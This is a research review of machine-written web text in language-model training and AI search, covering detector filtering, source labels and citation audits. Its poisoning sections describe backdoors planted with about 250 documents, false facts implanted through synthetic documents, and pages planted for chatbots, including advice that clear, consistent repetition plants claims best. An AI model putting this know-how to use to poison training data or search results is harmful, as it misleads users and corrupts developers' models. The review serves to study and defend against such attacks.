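The tradeoff in dropping pages depends on the detector and the age of the pages. Suppose a filter uses Open Pangram on 10,000 recent English-only pages, 33% of which are machine-written. At the detector's known error rates, the filter would remove about 2,380 machine-written pages and 300 human ones, reducing the machine-written share to about 13%. On pages archived before ChatGPT's release, the same filter would remove 4.5% of the corpus with almost no benefit.

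Developers can avoid that second loss without running a detector, since Common Crawl dates its snapshots and a pipeline can exempt pages captured before late 2022. Among newer pages, a filter would remove human writing unevenly, because Open Pangram makes far more mistakes on bilingual pages and on particular sites. A cap for each website would partly help, because a detector can judge a whole site more reliably than one page. But if a site's template triggers the detector, the cap would wrongly apply to the whole site.

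Whether a penalty on machine text improves accuracy depends on whether the wrong pages are machine-written. Suppose a developer gives machine text a tenth of the normal weight. If the hundred travel pages with the wrong year are machine-written and the archive's ten correct pages are human-written, the best prediction's probability for the wrong year falls from 91% to 50%. If people wrote the travel pages and the archive used a language model to write up its records, that probability rises from 91% to 99%.

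Dropping all machine text would also discard material that can help a model learn, such as the rewritten web pages in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Developers can, however, exempt text they generated themselves. Labelling loses the least because the pages stay in the corpus, but it only works if the model learns to treat labelled pages differently.

### A test of reweighting by detector

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested the second option. Their detector estimates the probability *q* that a text is machine-written, and the training program then samples texts with weights proportional to

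$$(1 - q)^b$$

where *b* is at least 1 and controls how strong the penalty is. With *b* = 1, a text with *q* = 0.2 is eight times as likely to be drawn as one with *q* = 0.9. With *b* = 2, it is 64 times as likely. The program can draw a text more than once, up to ten times.

Researchers fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia text over ten generations. After the first generation, the training pool also contained text written by the previous generation's model. When the pool was half human and half machine text, training on all of it made the models worse, but reweighting the text prevented this. With reweighting, the last model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text was between 1.5% and 26% lower, depending on the model and sampling method.

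Reweighting did better than filtering with a perfect detector that removed every machine-written text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen machine text is useful. But the reweighted models may have done better because they trained for longer. The reweighting method drew one and a half times as many samples as the pool contained, while the perfect detector left only the human-written half.

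Reweighting can work with an imperfect detector. The one in this experiment was 95% accurate on text similar to its training data and 86% accurate on unfamiliar subjects and an unfamiliar model. But the experiment only fine-tuned models, with at most 360 million weights, rather than pretraining them from scratch. It also supplied fresh copies of the same human text in every generation and did not measure factual accuracy. It is therefore good evidence that reweighting can prevent collapse in a small loop, but weak evidence that it would make a large model more truthful.

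### Filtering with more computing power

Filters may matter less for general quality as developers gain computing power. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens. The filtered versions were better for small models and short training runs. Models with at least 330 million weights reached their lowest loss on the unfiltered sample, after enough passes through the data.

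Even adding random strings of letters to the training data did large models little lasting harm, and adding pages with their words in random order eventually helped. One likely reason is that a large enough model can learn to distinguish junk from normal text, so the junk doesn't interfere with its predictions about normal text. Shuffled pages also still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

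For the 240-trillion-token Common Crawl collection that DCLM uses, the researchers predict that training on unfiltered data would beat training on data filtered by a standard set of rules at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Until training runs reach that scale, filtering remains a good way to choose which pages to train on when computing time is limited.

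False claims may still do harm despite this result. Mohri and colleagues measured prediction loss on three collections of text, one of them synthetic. They expect that a model trained on enough pages calling Copenhagen the capital of France would learn the error. A model can recognise a page of random letters by its form, but a fluent page with a wrong year has the same form as an accurate one.

They argue that such pages are rare in Common Crawl. GPT-5 mini searched for evidence on exam questions and found that, for astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratio was similar or better in the other three subjects. These are textbook questions, though, and the balance could be much worse for an obscure bridge. The pages also predate 2023, so they contain little machine-written text. The researchers say it is unclear whether more of it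 would be harmful.

### Why a few planted documents can matter

Planted documents can affect a model even when they are a tiny part of its training corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more text. The planted documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the models produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and otherwise wrote normally.

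Planting 250 documents in the training data was enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested, while 100 was not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In tests with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, the number of planted documents also mattered much more than their share of the data.

This may be because the training loss measures how well the model predicts the next words in its training text. If the trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, they provide every example of what comes after it, and adding billions of ordinary pages doesn't add any examples that contradict them.

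Most false claims compete with correct ones in the training data. If 100,000 documents give the right year for a famous bridge and 250 planted ones give a wrong year, the planted ones are about 0.25% of the evidence, and the model should barely change its prediction. If only ten pages give the right year for an obscure one, the same 250 documents are 96% of the evidence. This calculation suggests that obscure subjects are most at risk, but Souly and colleagues did not plant false claims and check whether the model repeated them in normal answers.

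They also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Existing filters provide little protection against planted text. Zhang and colleagues ran examples from three published poisoning attacks through their filters, along with clean versions of the same texts. Pass rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version passed more often.

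Little of the planted text the researchers studied has reached training data so far. In six Common Crawl snapshots from 2026, they found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed. In two earlier snapshots of FineWeb, with over 443 million documents, they found one page of nonsense from a different anti-crawler tool. They did not train a model on any of this text, so its effect is unknown. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, and each error the human checkers confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 documents. If Krestnikov's results for small models hold for larger models, many pages repeating the same false claim would do more harm than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

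## Whether models learn during training which sources to believe

A developer who labels suspect pages instead of dropping them relies on the model to learn how much to trust pages with that label. The pretraining loss has no term for who wrote a text, but a model could lower its loss by learning more from sources whose statements help predict what other documents contain. Researchers have tested this with artificial tags, real web addresses and fabricated documents, and their results seem at first to conflict.

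### Tags that predict reliability

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model would learn differently from two invented sources, one reliable and one unreliable. The experiment used the open model Pythia 2.8B and facts about 4,000 famous people. Each person had a random alias, such as "xyz", and each source had a random six-character tag that meant nothing to the model beforehand.

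1. In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on definitions and on questions with answers, all as separate documents. A definition gives a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The questions use only the alias, so one might ask what xyz did and give the answer "Queen".
2. For 1,000 people, the definitions had the reliable tag and the answers were true of the person named. For another 1,000, the definitions had the unreliable tag and the answers were false of that person.
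3. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, 320 with each tag. There were no questions, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was worth believing.
4. The researchers then asked about the new aliases without showing any tag.

The model answered questions better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them in its answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant, based on 20 runs with different random tags and aliases. The gap was wider when they asked for the name behind an alias, though the model got fewer of those questions right.

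The second stage also included 320 definitions with a tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind these aliases, the model did better than it did on aliases defined with the reliable tag. The reliable tag did better when the researchers trained on the data from both stages together, but they don't know why the order mattered. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn less from a source with a bad record than from one with a good record, but weaker evidence that a good record is better than none. That comparison matters on the web because anyone can register a new domain, which has no record.

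The effect became noticeable in Pythia models at about one billion weights and grew with model size. Larger models have also learned more about famous people, which may explain part of the growth. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect a wrong answer about where he lived. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and, weakly, in a 70-million-weight model that the researchers trained from scratch on a number puzzle.

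In another version of the experiment, each tag was right only some of the time. When the tags were unrelated to accuracy, the model ignored them. When they were 95% reliable, the model learned the good source's few false definitions more strongly than the bad source's few true ones. It did this even though the questions in its training data contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. A source's record can therefore outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim.

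"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the other training documents. If a hundred travel pages repeat the wrong opening year for a bridge, a source that gives the same year will seem more reliable on that point than an archive that gives the correct one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way.

They found only a partial explanation for the effect. After the first stage, training on definitions with the reliable tag changed the model's weights in directions more like those produced by the matching questions, so learning the definition also helped with the answers. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations while it answered. With the standard word order, the classifier couldn't identify which tag had accompanied an alias, so the model was probably not recalling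 the source and checking its record when it answered. If large models learn reliability in the same way, they may be unable to revise what they learned from a source that later turns out to be bad.

### Web addresses and other labels in pretraining

A web address could serve as the tag in ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version with biographies of invented people. One eighth of the training text was about a fixed group of people, and the model saw each of their biographies 100 times. The rest was "junk" biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared.

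The junk reduced the amount the model stored about the fixed group by a factor of 20, but by only a factor of two when the researchers put the same special token in front of every useful biography. A model with 100 million weights would store roughly 100 million bits of useful knowledge without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the token. The researchers did not tell the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that models could learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge.

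But all the people were invented, so the junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones. They differed in that their facts didn't come up again. Junk that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did no harm. The standard for usefulness here is repetition, so a true claim that appears once in an archive would count as junk and a false one repeated on a hundred pages would count as useful knowledge.

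Gao and colleagues, whose model matched ordinary training on a third less data, used real web domains. They left the domains out of the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) could not reproduce that result with different data and test software, but they found a gain from a related method, which put each page's full address before 90% of documents throughout training. A 1.5-billion-weight model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

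That gain was larger when each question came with five worked examples. The average score on nine tests rose from 46.7 to 47.8 with the examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 without them. Labels for educational quality or topic did not help in either case.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that more detailed labels did help. They replaced the earlier three-level quality label with a score in steps of a tenth of a point, and had a language model write a free-form topic for each document instead of choosing from 576 combinations of topic and format.

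| Label before each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, detailed | 47.3 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Topic and format, detailed | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |

With the detailed quality score, too, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion. Using the score and the address together gave no further benefit by the end of training. The score comes from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which measures educational value, not truth.

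Developers of at least one large released model already use such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes starting each training text with a short line that gives its type, language, subject and source, with the stated purpose of making training more efficient.

### Faster learning is not better judgement

These pretraining studies mostly measure how quickly a model learns, which could improve even if the model never learns which sources are right. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, using the same string for every page from that domain. The average score was 56.7, the same as with real domains, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Labeling each document by topic instead gave 56.6. The improvement therefore didn't depend on the names of the sites, or even on grouping documents by source.

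The random strings don't rule out the possibility that the model learns which sources are reliable, since Krasheninnikov's tags were random too. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents, or may just organise what it learns better, without knowing which groups are good. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. *Beyond URLs* points out that the end of an address often summarises the page, so full addresses may also help simply by making the text that follows easier to predict.

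The bridge example shows how labels could improve a model's predictions without teaching it which source to believe. Without labels, the best prediction gives the travel pages' wrong year, 1931, a probability of 91%. If every page starts with its domain, the model can predict 1931 after the travel site's name and 1932 after the archive's, and the loss on that token falls almost to zero. But a user who asks when the bridge opened doesn't name a domain. The documents in the last part of Gao's training have no labels either, so the best prediction there is still 91% for 1931, even though the model has learned which year each source gives.

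Models trained with web addresses learn that sources differ. Gao and colleagues put different domains in front of the same questions. On a test of common knowledge, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 60.9% with the trivia site factmonster.com, 53.6% with the message board 4chan.org, and 54.7% with no domain. *KoCo* (2026) replaces the address with a description, such as "academic" for the source and "pedagogical" for the content. Choosing a suitable description for each test raised the average score by 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for addresses. These gains could mean that the model has learned that some sources are more accurate, or that it continues the text in the style of a trivia site, where correct answers are more common.

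The most direct evidence on false beliefs comes from TruthfulQA, a test based on popular misconceptions. Gao's model scored 38.5% with domain labels and 35.2% without. Training on 50% more data or filtering more strictly also raised the score, each to 37.8%. Each result comes from a single training run and at most 1,000 questions, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The improvement is encouraging, but chance could account for much of it, and it may have nothing to do with sources.

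### False facts implanted with synthetic documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested belief more directly by trying to make models accept false facts. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually for one fact at a time.

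They then tested whether the model used the fact when nobody had mentioned it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, the researchers challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, or having another model argue against it over four turns.

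How well a belief survived depended mainly on how plausible it was beforehand:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, and looked like genuine knowledge inside the model |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold; three of five looked like genuine knowledge |
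| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly took hold, but differed from genuine knowledge inside the model |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fragile, and differed from genuine knowledge inside the model |

The comparison with genuine knowledge comes from a separate experiment on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. A difference in activations between genuine knowledge and claims learned from synthetic documents doesn't prove that the model disbelieves those claims, since the difference may also come from something odd about the documents.

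In the gravity example, the model's false belief was fragile. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the original model assigned to the false version explained about 60% of the variation in how well the model adopted it, on most tests. So earlier training gives a model some protection against false documents, but the least on recent events and details that seldom appeared in its training data.

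False beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, far more than the 250 that created a backdoor in the pretraining experiments on planted documents. The number may be higher because most of the false claims contradicted what the model had already learned, while nothing in the other training data contradicted the backdoor. The experiments also used different models and stages of training, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

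Slocum and colleagues also edited the documents to change how trustworthy they seemed. In one version, all the people and institutions were well known and credible, in another they were fictional but believable, and a third had none. The model believed the false fact about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the reduction is unclear.

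In a related test, the researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the false story in places, supported it only vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Making the documents more consistent or more direct greatly increased belief in the story, while making them more realistic helped much less. Someone who wants to plant a claim in training data may therefore gain much less from imitating a respected newspaper than from repeating the claim clearly and without contradictions.

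A warning inside a document may do little to stop a model from believing it. gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, ran informal fine-tuning experiments after reading *Negation Neglect*, a paper about models that fail to learn negations. Models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document below was false. They believed the document significantly less if it was attributed to a known fiction author, or if a credible expert said it was wrong. This suggests that some credibility cues work, perhaps because the models had often seen them used that way in pretraining.

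### Whether the findings conflict

Krasheninnikov's model learned more from a source with a good record, but Slocum's model learned about as much from documents with no recognisable source as from documents that cited famous institutions. Slocum and colleagues designed their credibility test with Krasheninnikov's result in mind, and they limit their conclusion to their own setting. The two settings differ in at least three ways that could explain why their results differ.

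In Krasheninnikov's first stage, the training data showed which tag was reliable, because one was right for 1,000 people and the other was wrong for 1,000. Slocum's documents all agreed about a single fact, so they didn't show whether one institution was more accurate than another. The model could use only what it had learned about these institutions in pretraining.

Repetition may explain part of the difference. Krasheninnikov's model was trained on each new definition ten times, while Slocum's was trained on tens of thousands of documents about the same fact. A modest preference for credible sources could disappear at that volume. Suppose a credible document adds 0.002 to the log odds of a claim and any other document adds 0.001. Starting from even odds, 1,000 documents would raise the probability to 88% if they were credible and 73% if not. After 40,000, both probabilities would be almost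 100%. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because everyday language did lower belief on some tests, so belief wasn't at its maximum on all of them.

A tag at the start of every definition is an easier cue to recognise than a professor's name in the middle of an article. Even with tags, the effect depended on word order and was strongest when the person's name came last in the definition.

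Both experiments fine-tuned a model that had already finished pretraining, so the stage of training can't explain the difference. It does limit what we can learn from them about pretraining. The studies with web addresses covered pretraining, but they didn't test whether a model believed one source over another.

A newer study supports the first explanation. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document began with a tag that stated the false fact. They then put a new false fact inside the tag in the model's prompt. Before training, the model treated such a fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The meaning of a tag can therefore carry over to new claims if the model has seen enough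 varied examples.

That experiment tested facts given in the prompt, not facts stored in the weights. Part of the rise also came from a change in how the model described its source. The original model often went along with a tagged fact but said it came from the prompt, which Sutradhar and Roger counted as a failure.

The findings are therefore compatible, because a model can learn how reliable a source is when the source has a visible label and a record across many subjects, but may still accept a false claim that thousands of consistent documents repeat, whatever names they mention. Real corpora contain both situations, but developers usually remove web addresses, the clearest labels, before training. A coordinated campaign to spread one false claim is more like Slocum's corpus.

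A developer who labels machine-written text can't assume that a model will keep what it learns from that text separate from everything else. Slocum's synthetic documents, which taught the model a false claim, all began with the same marker, and the ordinary web pages had none. The model still used the claim in normal conversation, not only after the marker.

### An experiment that could decide it

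To find out whether source reliability matters in pretraining, researchers would have to make sources disagree about the same fact. Krasheninnikov's second stage gave only one definition for each alias, so it measured how much the model absorbed from each source, but not which source would win. A more decisive experiment could work as follows:

1. Invent several thousand facts with two possible answers each, and a few hundred web domains. Some domains are right 95% of the time, others 75% or 50%.
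2. Have each domain publish pages on many subjects, and let other pages confirm or contradict them, so that a model could work out each domain's record.
3. Add these pages to an ordinary web corpus and pretrain three models with at least a billion weights. The first sees the correct domain before each page, the second a randomly chosen one, and the third none.
4. Include new facts on which a 95% domain and a 75% domain disagree, with anywhere from one page to 10,000 on each side.
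5. Ask the models about these facts without mentioning a domain.

A second copy of the corpus should swap the two domains' claims, to check that the model isn't favouring one answer for some other reason. *MAPLE* (2026) uses a similar switching test for news from different places, where the right answer depends on the location. It finds that keeping a page's origin in pretraining gives a modest but consistent benefit, mostly from the web address, and suggests that the same test could compare types of source.

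The result could be expressed as an exchange rate, the number of pages from the weaker domain needed to balance one page from the stronger. When a question has two possible answers, a claim from a source that is right 95% of the time should multiply the odds of the answer it supports by 19, and one from a source that is right 75% of the time should multiply them by 3. If the claims are independent, a calibrated model would have an exchange rate of log 19 / log 3, or about 2.7. A model that only counts pages would have a rate of 1.

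If the model with correct domains were the only one with a rate well above 1, it would have learned which sources to believe. If its rate fell towards 1 as the number of pages grew into the thousands, repetition would probably explain why credibility mattered so little in Slocum's experiment. Researchers could test whether the stage of training matters by repeating the fourth step as fine-tuning, and whether the kind of cue matters by replacing the domain labels with institutions' names in the text.

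The same design could test labels for machine text. Researchers would label half of the pages as machine-written and keep accuracy equal in both halves. Krasheninnikov's results suggest that a model would learn to ignore the label, since it would be unrelated to accuracy. If the machine-written pages were wrong more often, the model should learn to discount them, but only to the extent that other pages revealed their errors.

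## Which pages AI search tools cite, and pages planted for them to find

A model that learned little in training about which sources to believe can still answer well if a search system gives it good pages.

### From question to citation

A claim on a web page reaches an answer in five steps, and a tool could take reliability into account at any of them:

1. Deciding whether to search. ChatGPT searched for 58% of questions that compare things such as products or companies in early August 2026, according to Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking*. It answered the rest from memory. A tool could search more often on subjects where its memory is weak.
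2. Writing the query. If a user asks why a bridge opened in 1931, a query that includes the year will favour pages that repeat it. A query for the bridge's opening date leaves the question open.
3. Ranking. The search engine chooses pages from its index and puts them in order. It can use links, dates and a site's history as well as the wording.
4. Reading. The tool puts extracts from some of the results into the model's input, and could leave out sites with a bad record.
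5. Citing. The model writes an answer and links to some of the pages.

Deployed chatbots don't cite most of their search results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that DeepSeek cited 34.1% of its results, Claude 19.9%, ChatGPT 13.3% and Grok 1.8%. A page can influence an answer without being cited, so citation counts are only a rough measure of influence.

A citation doesn't guarantee that the cited page supports the claim, either. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had no support in the cited source. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a Columbia Journalism Review test of eight tools in March 2025, found invented links and links to copies of news articles instead of the originals. A link to a copy hides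 the original publisher, whose record a reader would want to know.

Tools also differ in how many pages they cite and what kind. Between June and September 2026, ChatGPT linked to an average of 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini to 10.1, according to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026). Across its 651 queries, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to providers' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third parties. A company's website is a good source for its prices but a poor one for judging whether its product is the best.

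Audits of these tools are hard to generalise for three reasons. First, citations can change quickly. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings held steady. Second, results from a developer interface may not match the app. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports that OpenAI's interface was more likely to cite the same sites as ChatGPT than the same exact pages. Third, many audits switch search on for every question, which changes the answers to questions that ChatGPT would normally answer from memory.

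### Machine text among the cited pages

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the same web interfaces ordinary users have. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram flagged 3,056 of those (16%) as machine-written.

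The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is a share of all the pages it cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract. If they could read 73% of its pages, the average for the whole sample, then Pangram flagged about 10% of the readable ones, still far below Copilot's share.

The share of pages flagged was 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. The environment had the largest number of flagged pages, though the paper's text wrongly describes it as having the highest share. The totals include unreadable pages, so these percentages understate the share among readable pages. The environmental questions came from a different collection, made up of questions that people, mostly in France, asked a climate chatbot in 2023, so the type of question may explain some of the difference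 between topics.

Most of the machine text came from sites that the tools rarely cited. The 25 most cited sites, including Wikipedia and several government sites, received 24% of all citations but supplied only 3% of the flagged pages. The tools cited 59% of the sites just once. Experience can give a search tool plenty of evidence about Wikipedia's reliability, but little about the reliability of a small health site that it cites once. Factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool", supplied 28 of the flagged pages.

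The true share of machine text is probably higher than 16%. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing machine text, it did not flag 33. If all 105 were machine-written and the cited pages were equally hard to detect, the corrected share would be about 23%.

The audit did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate. Some were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of journal papers, where a flag might mean only that researchers had used a model to polish their English. The audit is good evidence that these tools cite machine-written text, but it can't show that citing it made their answers worse.

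Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports that 18% of the articles ChatGPT and Perplexity cited in 2025 were machine-written. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), a later study from the same firm, flagged 38.9% of ChatGPT's references as machine-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

The higher figures may be due to the method as much as to any change in ChatGPT. Druck and Smith used GPTZero instead of Pangram and counted text that mixed human and machine writing. Most of their questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and companies publish many articles to attract those searches. Someone asking about vaccines is likely to get a different mix of pages.

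It is also unclear whether machine text makes up a larger share of these tools' citations than of the web. The 16% in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit is above Pew Research Center's 10% for English web pages but below Visokay and colleagues' 33%. The three studies used different detectors or settings. A fair comparison would run one detector on the cited pages and on the other pages the tool could have cited for the same questions.

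### Whether search engines and models favour machine text

Many search engines now use neural ranking models, which compare a query with a page by meaning as well as by shared words. Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that such models ranked machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. This comparison isolates the effect of wording, but web search engines also use other signals, such as links between sites, which could outweigh it.

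In Graphite's 2025 study, only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search were machine-written, although about half of new articles were. This doesn't rule out a preference for machine wording, because pages that rank well are often old or on well-connected sites, and both kinds contain less machine text.

A model may also favour machine text after the search engine has found it. Druck and Smith tested this by giving models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a question and the text of real web pages that a search tool had cited in answering that question. Each model answered ten times. Druck and Smith then turned one of the answers into an online article, replaced one of the original pages with it, and repeated the process. In other versions, they replaced every page at once, or added the new articles to a pool that the model searched.

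One question was who the best Twitch streamers were. At first, GPT-5.2 named some streamers in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. After five rounds of replacing one page at a time, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc appeared in all ten, and Ninja, whom the model had often named at first, appeared in none. Repeating the simulation produced a different list each time.

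Druck and Smith call this RAG collapse. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved documents. The collapse happened in 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (80%), and did not happen when they added no articles by the model. Even after the researchers controlled for quality, the models cited their own articles more often than the original pages, including machine-written originals.

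The simulations gave the models only each page's title and text, without its web address, so the models had little information about where a page came from. The result shows how a model chooses when it has to rely mainly on content and style. Relevance may explain part of the preference, because each article was an expanded answer to the exact question, while the original pages had other purposes. A quality score might not fully capture that advantage.

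Most of the simulations also assumed that the search system would find the model's articles, but on the web an article based on one ChatGPT answer has to compete with all the other pages. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) points out that the company behind the study has an interest in the subject, since it advises businesses on how to appear in AI answers.

Collapse here means a loss of variety, which is a problem for restaurant recommendations and desirable for factual questions. But if the first answer gives the wrong year for the bridge, articles based on it could make that error more common in later answers.

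### How credible the cited pages are

Other researchers have graded cited pages directly, without asking who wrote them. In Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, a language model scored 3,996 pages that 12 systems had returned for 100 questions. It gave each page a score from 1 to 5 on eight measures:

- relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality;
- freshness and clarity of layout;
- the accountability of the author, the accountability of the site's owner, and the reputation of the site.

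GPT-5's sources had a weighted total of 89.1 out of 100, compared with 83.4 for Grok 4.1 Fast's and 79.9 for the top results from Google Search. Results from Tavily, a search tool for AI systems, came last with 78.3. GPT-5's sources scored highest on six measures, including accuracy and all three that concern who is behind a page, but Google's results were slightly more relevant to the questions than GPT-5's.

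Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5's sources overlapped least with Google's results and Tavily's overlapped most, at 55%. They conclude that AI search finds good evidence that ordinary search misses. This may be true of GPT-5, but low overlap with Google doesn't by itself make a tool better. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly below Google, though only 21% of its sources were in Google's results.

The small differences in the ranking are not very reliable. Eleven of the 12 systems are within about five points of each other, which is a quarter of a point on the original 1-to-5 scale. The grading model was tuned on 45 pages that two graduate students scored, and its scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the measure. One of the paper's researchers works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

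Another experiment tested whether a better search tool can make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek's model without reasoning scored 70.1 with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee. The reasoning model scored 75.8 with Tavily and 74.1 with Gensee. Switching to Gensee or to the reasoning model helped by about the same amount, but doing both did not help further. In one example, the reasoning model searched again because Tavily's results covered only some of a shopper's requirements.

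Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) used outside ratings of whole websites, instead of grading individual pages, to judge the sources that chat assistants cite (*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*). They asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined. They worded the request for each claim in six ways, some as a user checking the claim and some as a user who already believed it. They looked up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that rates about 8,000 sites, and added ratings for other types of site, such as government sites.

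| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Chats citing a disinformation site | Sources per chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 20 |

The remaining rated sites were in between. Non-credible sites received few citations overall, but an assistant that cites 20 sources has more chances to include a bad one, so about one GPT-5 chat in seven cited a disinformation site. Such a citation doesn't always mean the answer was wrong, since an assistant can link to a false story to debunk it.

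GPT-5 ranks last for credible citations in the study by Vykopal and colleagues but first in SourceBench. The two studies used different questions, and only SourceBench judged the cited pages themselves. Vykopal and colleagues also left unrated sites out of their percentages. Small and new sites are the least likely to have a rating, and Allaham and Diakopoulos found most of the machine-written text on such sites.

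When GPT-5 used its slower thinking mode, 85.8% of its citations went to credible sites and 0.4% to non-credible ones, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% otherwise. But GPT-5 switched to this mode automatically, in only 58 of 600 chats, and the questions in those chats may have had better sources available. When the user asked as a believer, GPT-4o's share of non-credible citations rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

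### Pages planted for chatbots

Some publishers write pages mainly for AI search tools to find, a practice marketers call generative engine optimization. Axios describes companies that post rankings with their own products at the top, or pay people to recommend the products on Reddit. Google has a policy against pages designed to manipulate search, regardless of who wrote them.

Governments use the same method. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* relays an August 2026 *Guardian* report about a website that posed as an American think tank. The site published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days, and none named an author. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. This is evidence of an attempt to influence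 chatbots, but it doesn't show how often they cited the reports. Rapid publication and missing authors are clues that a search tool could check without judging the wording.

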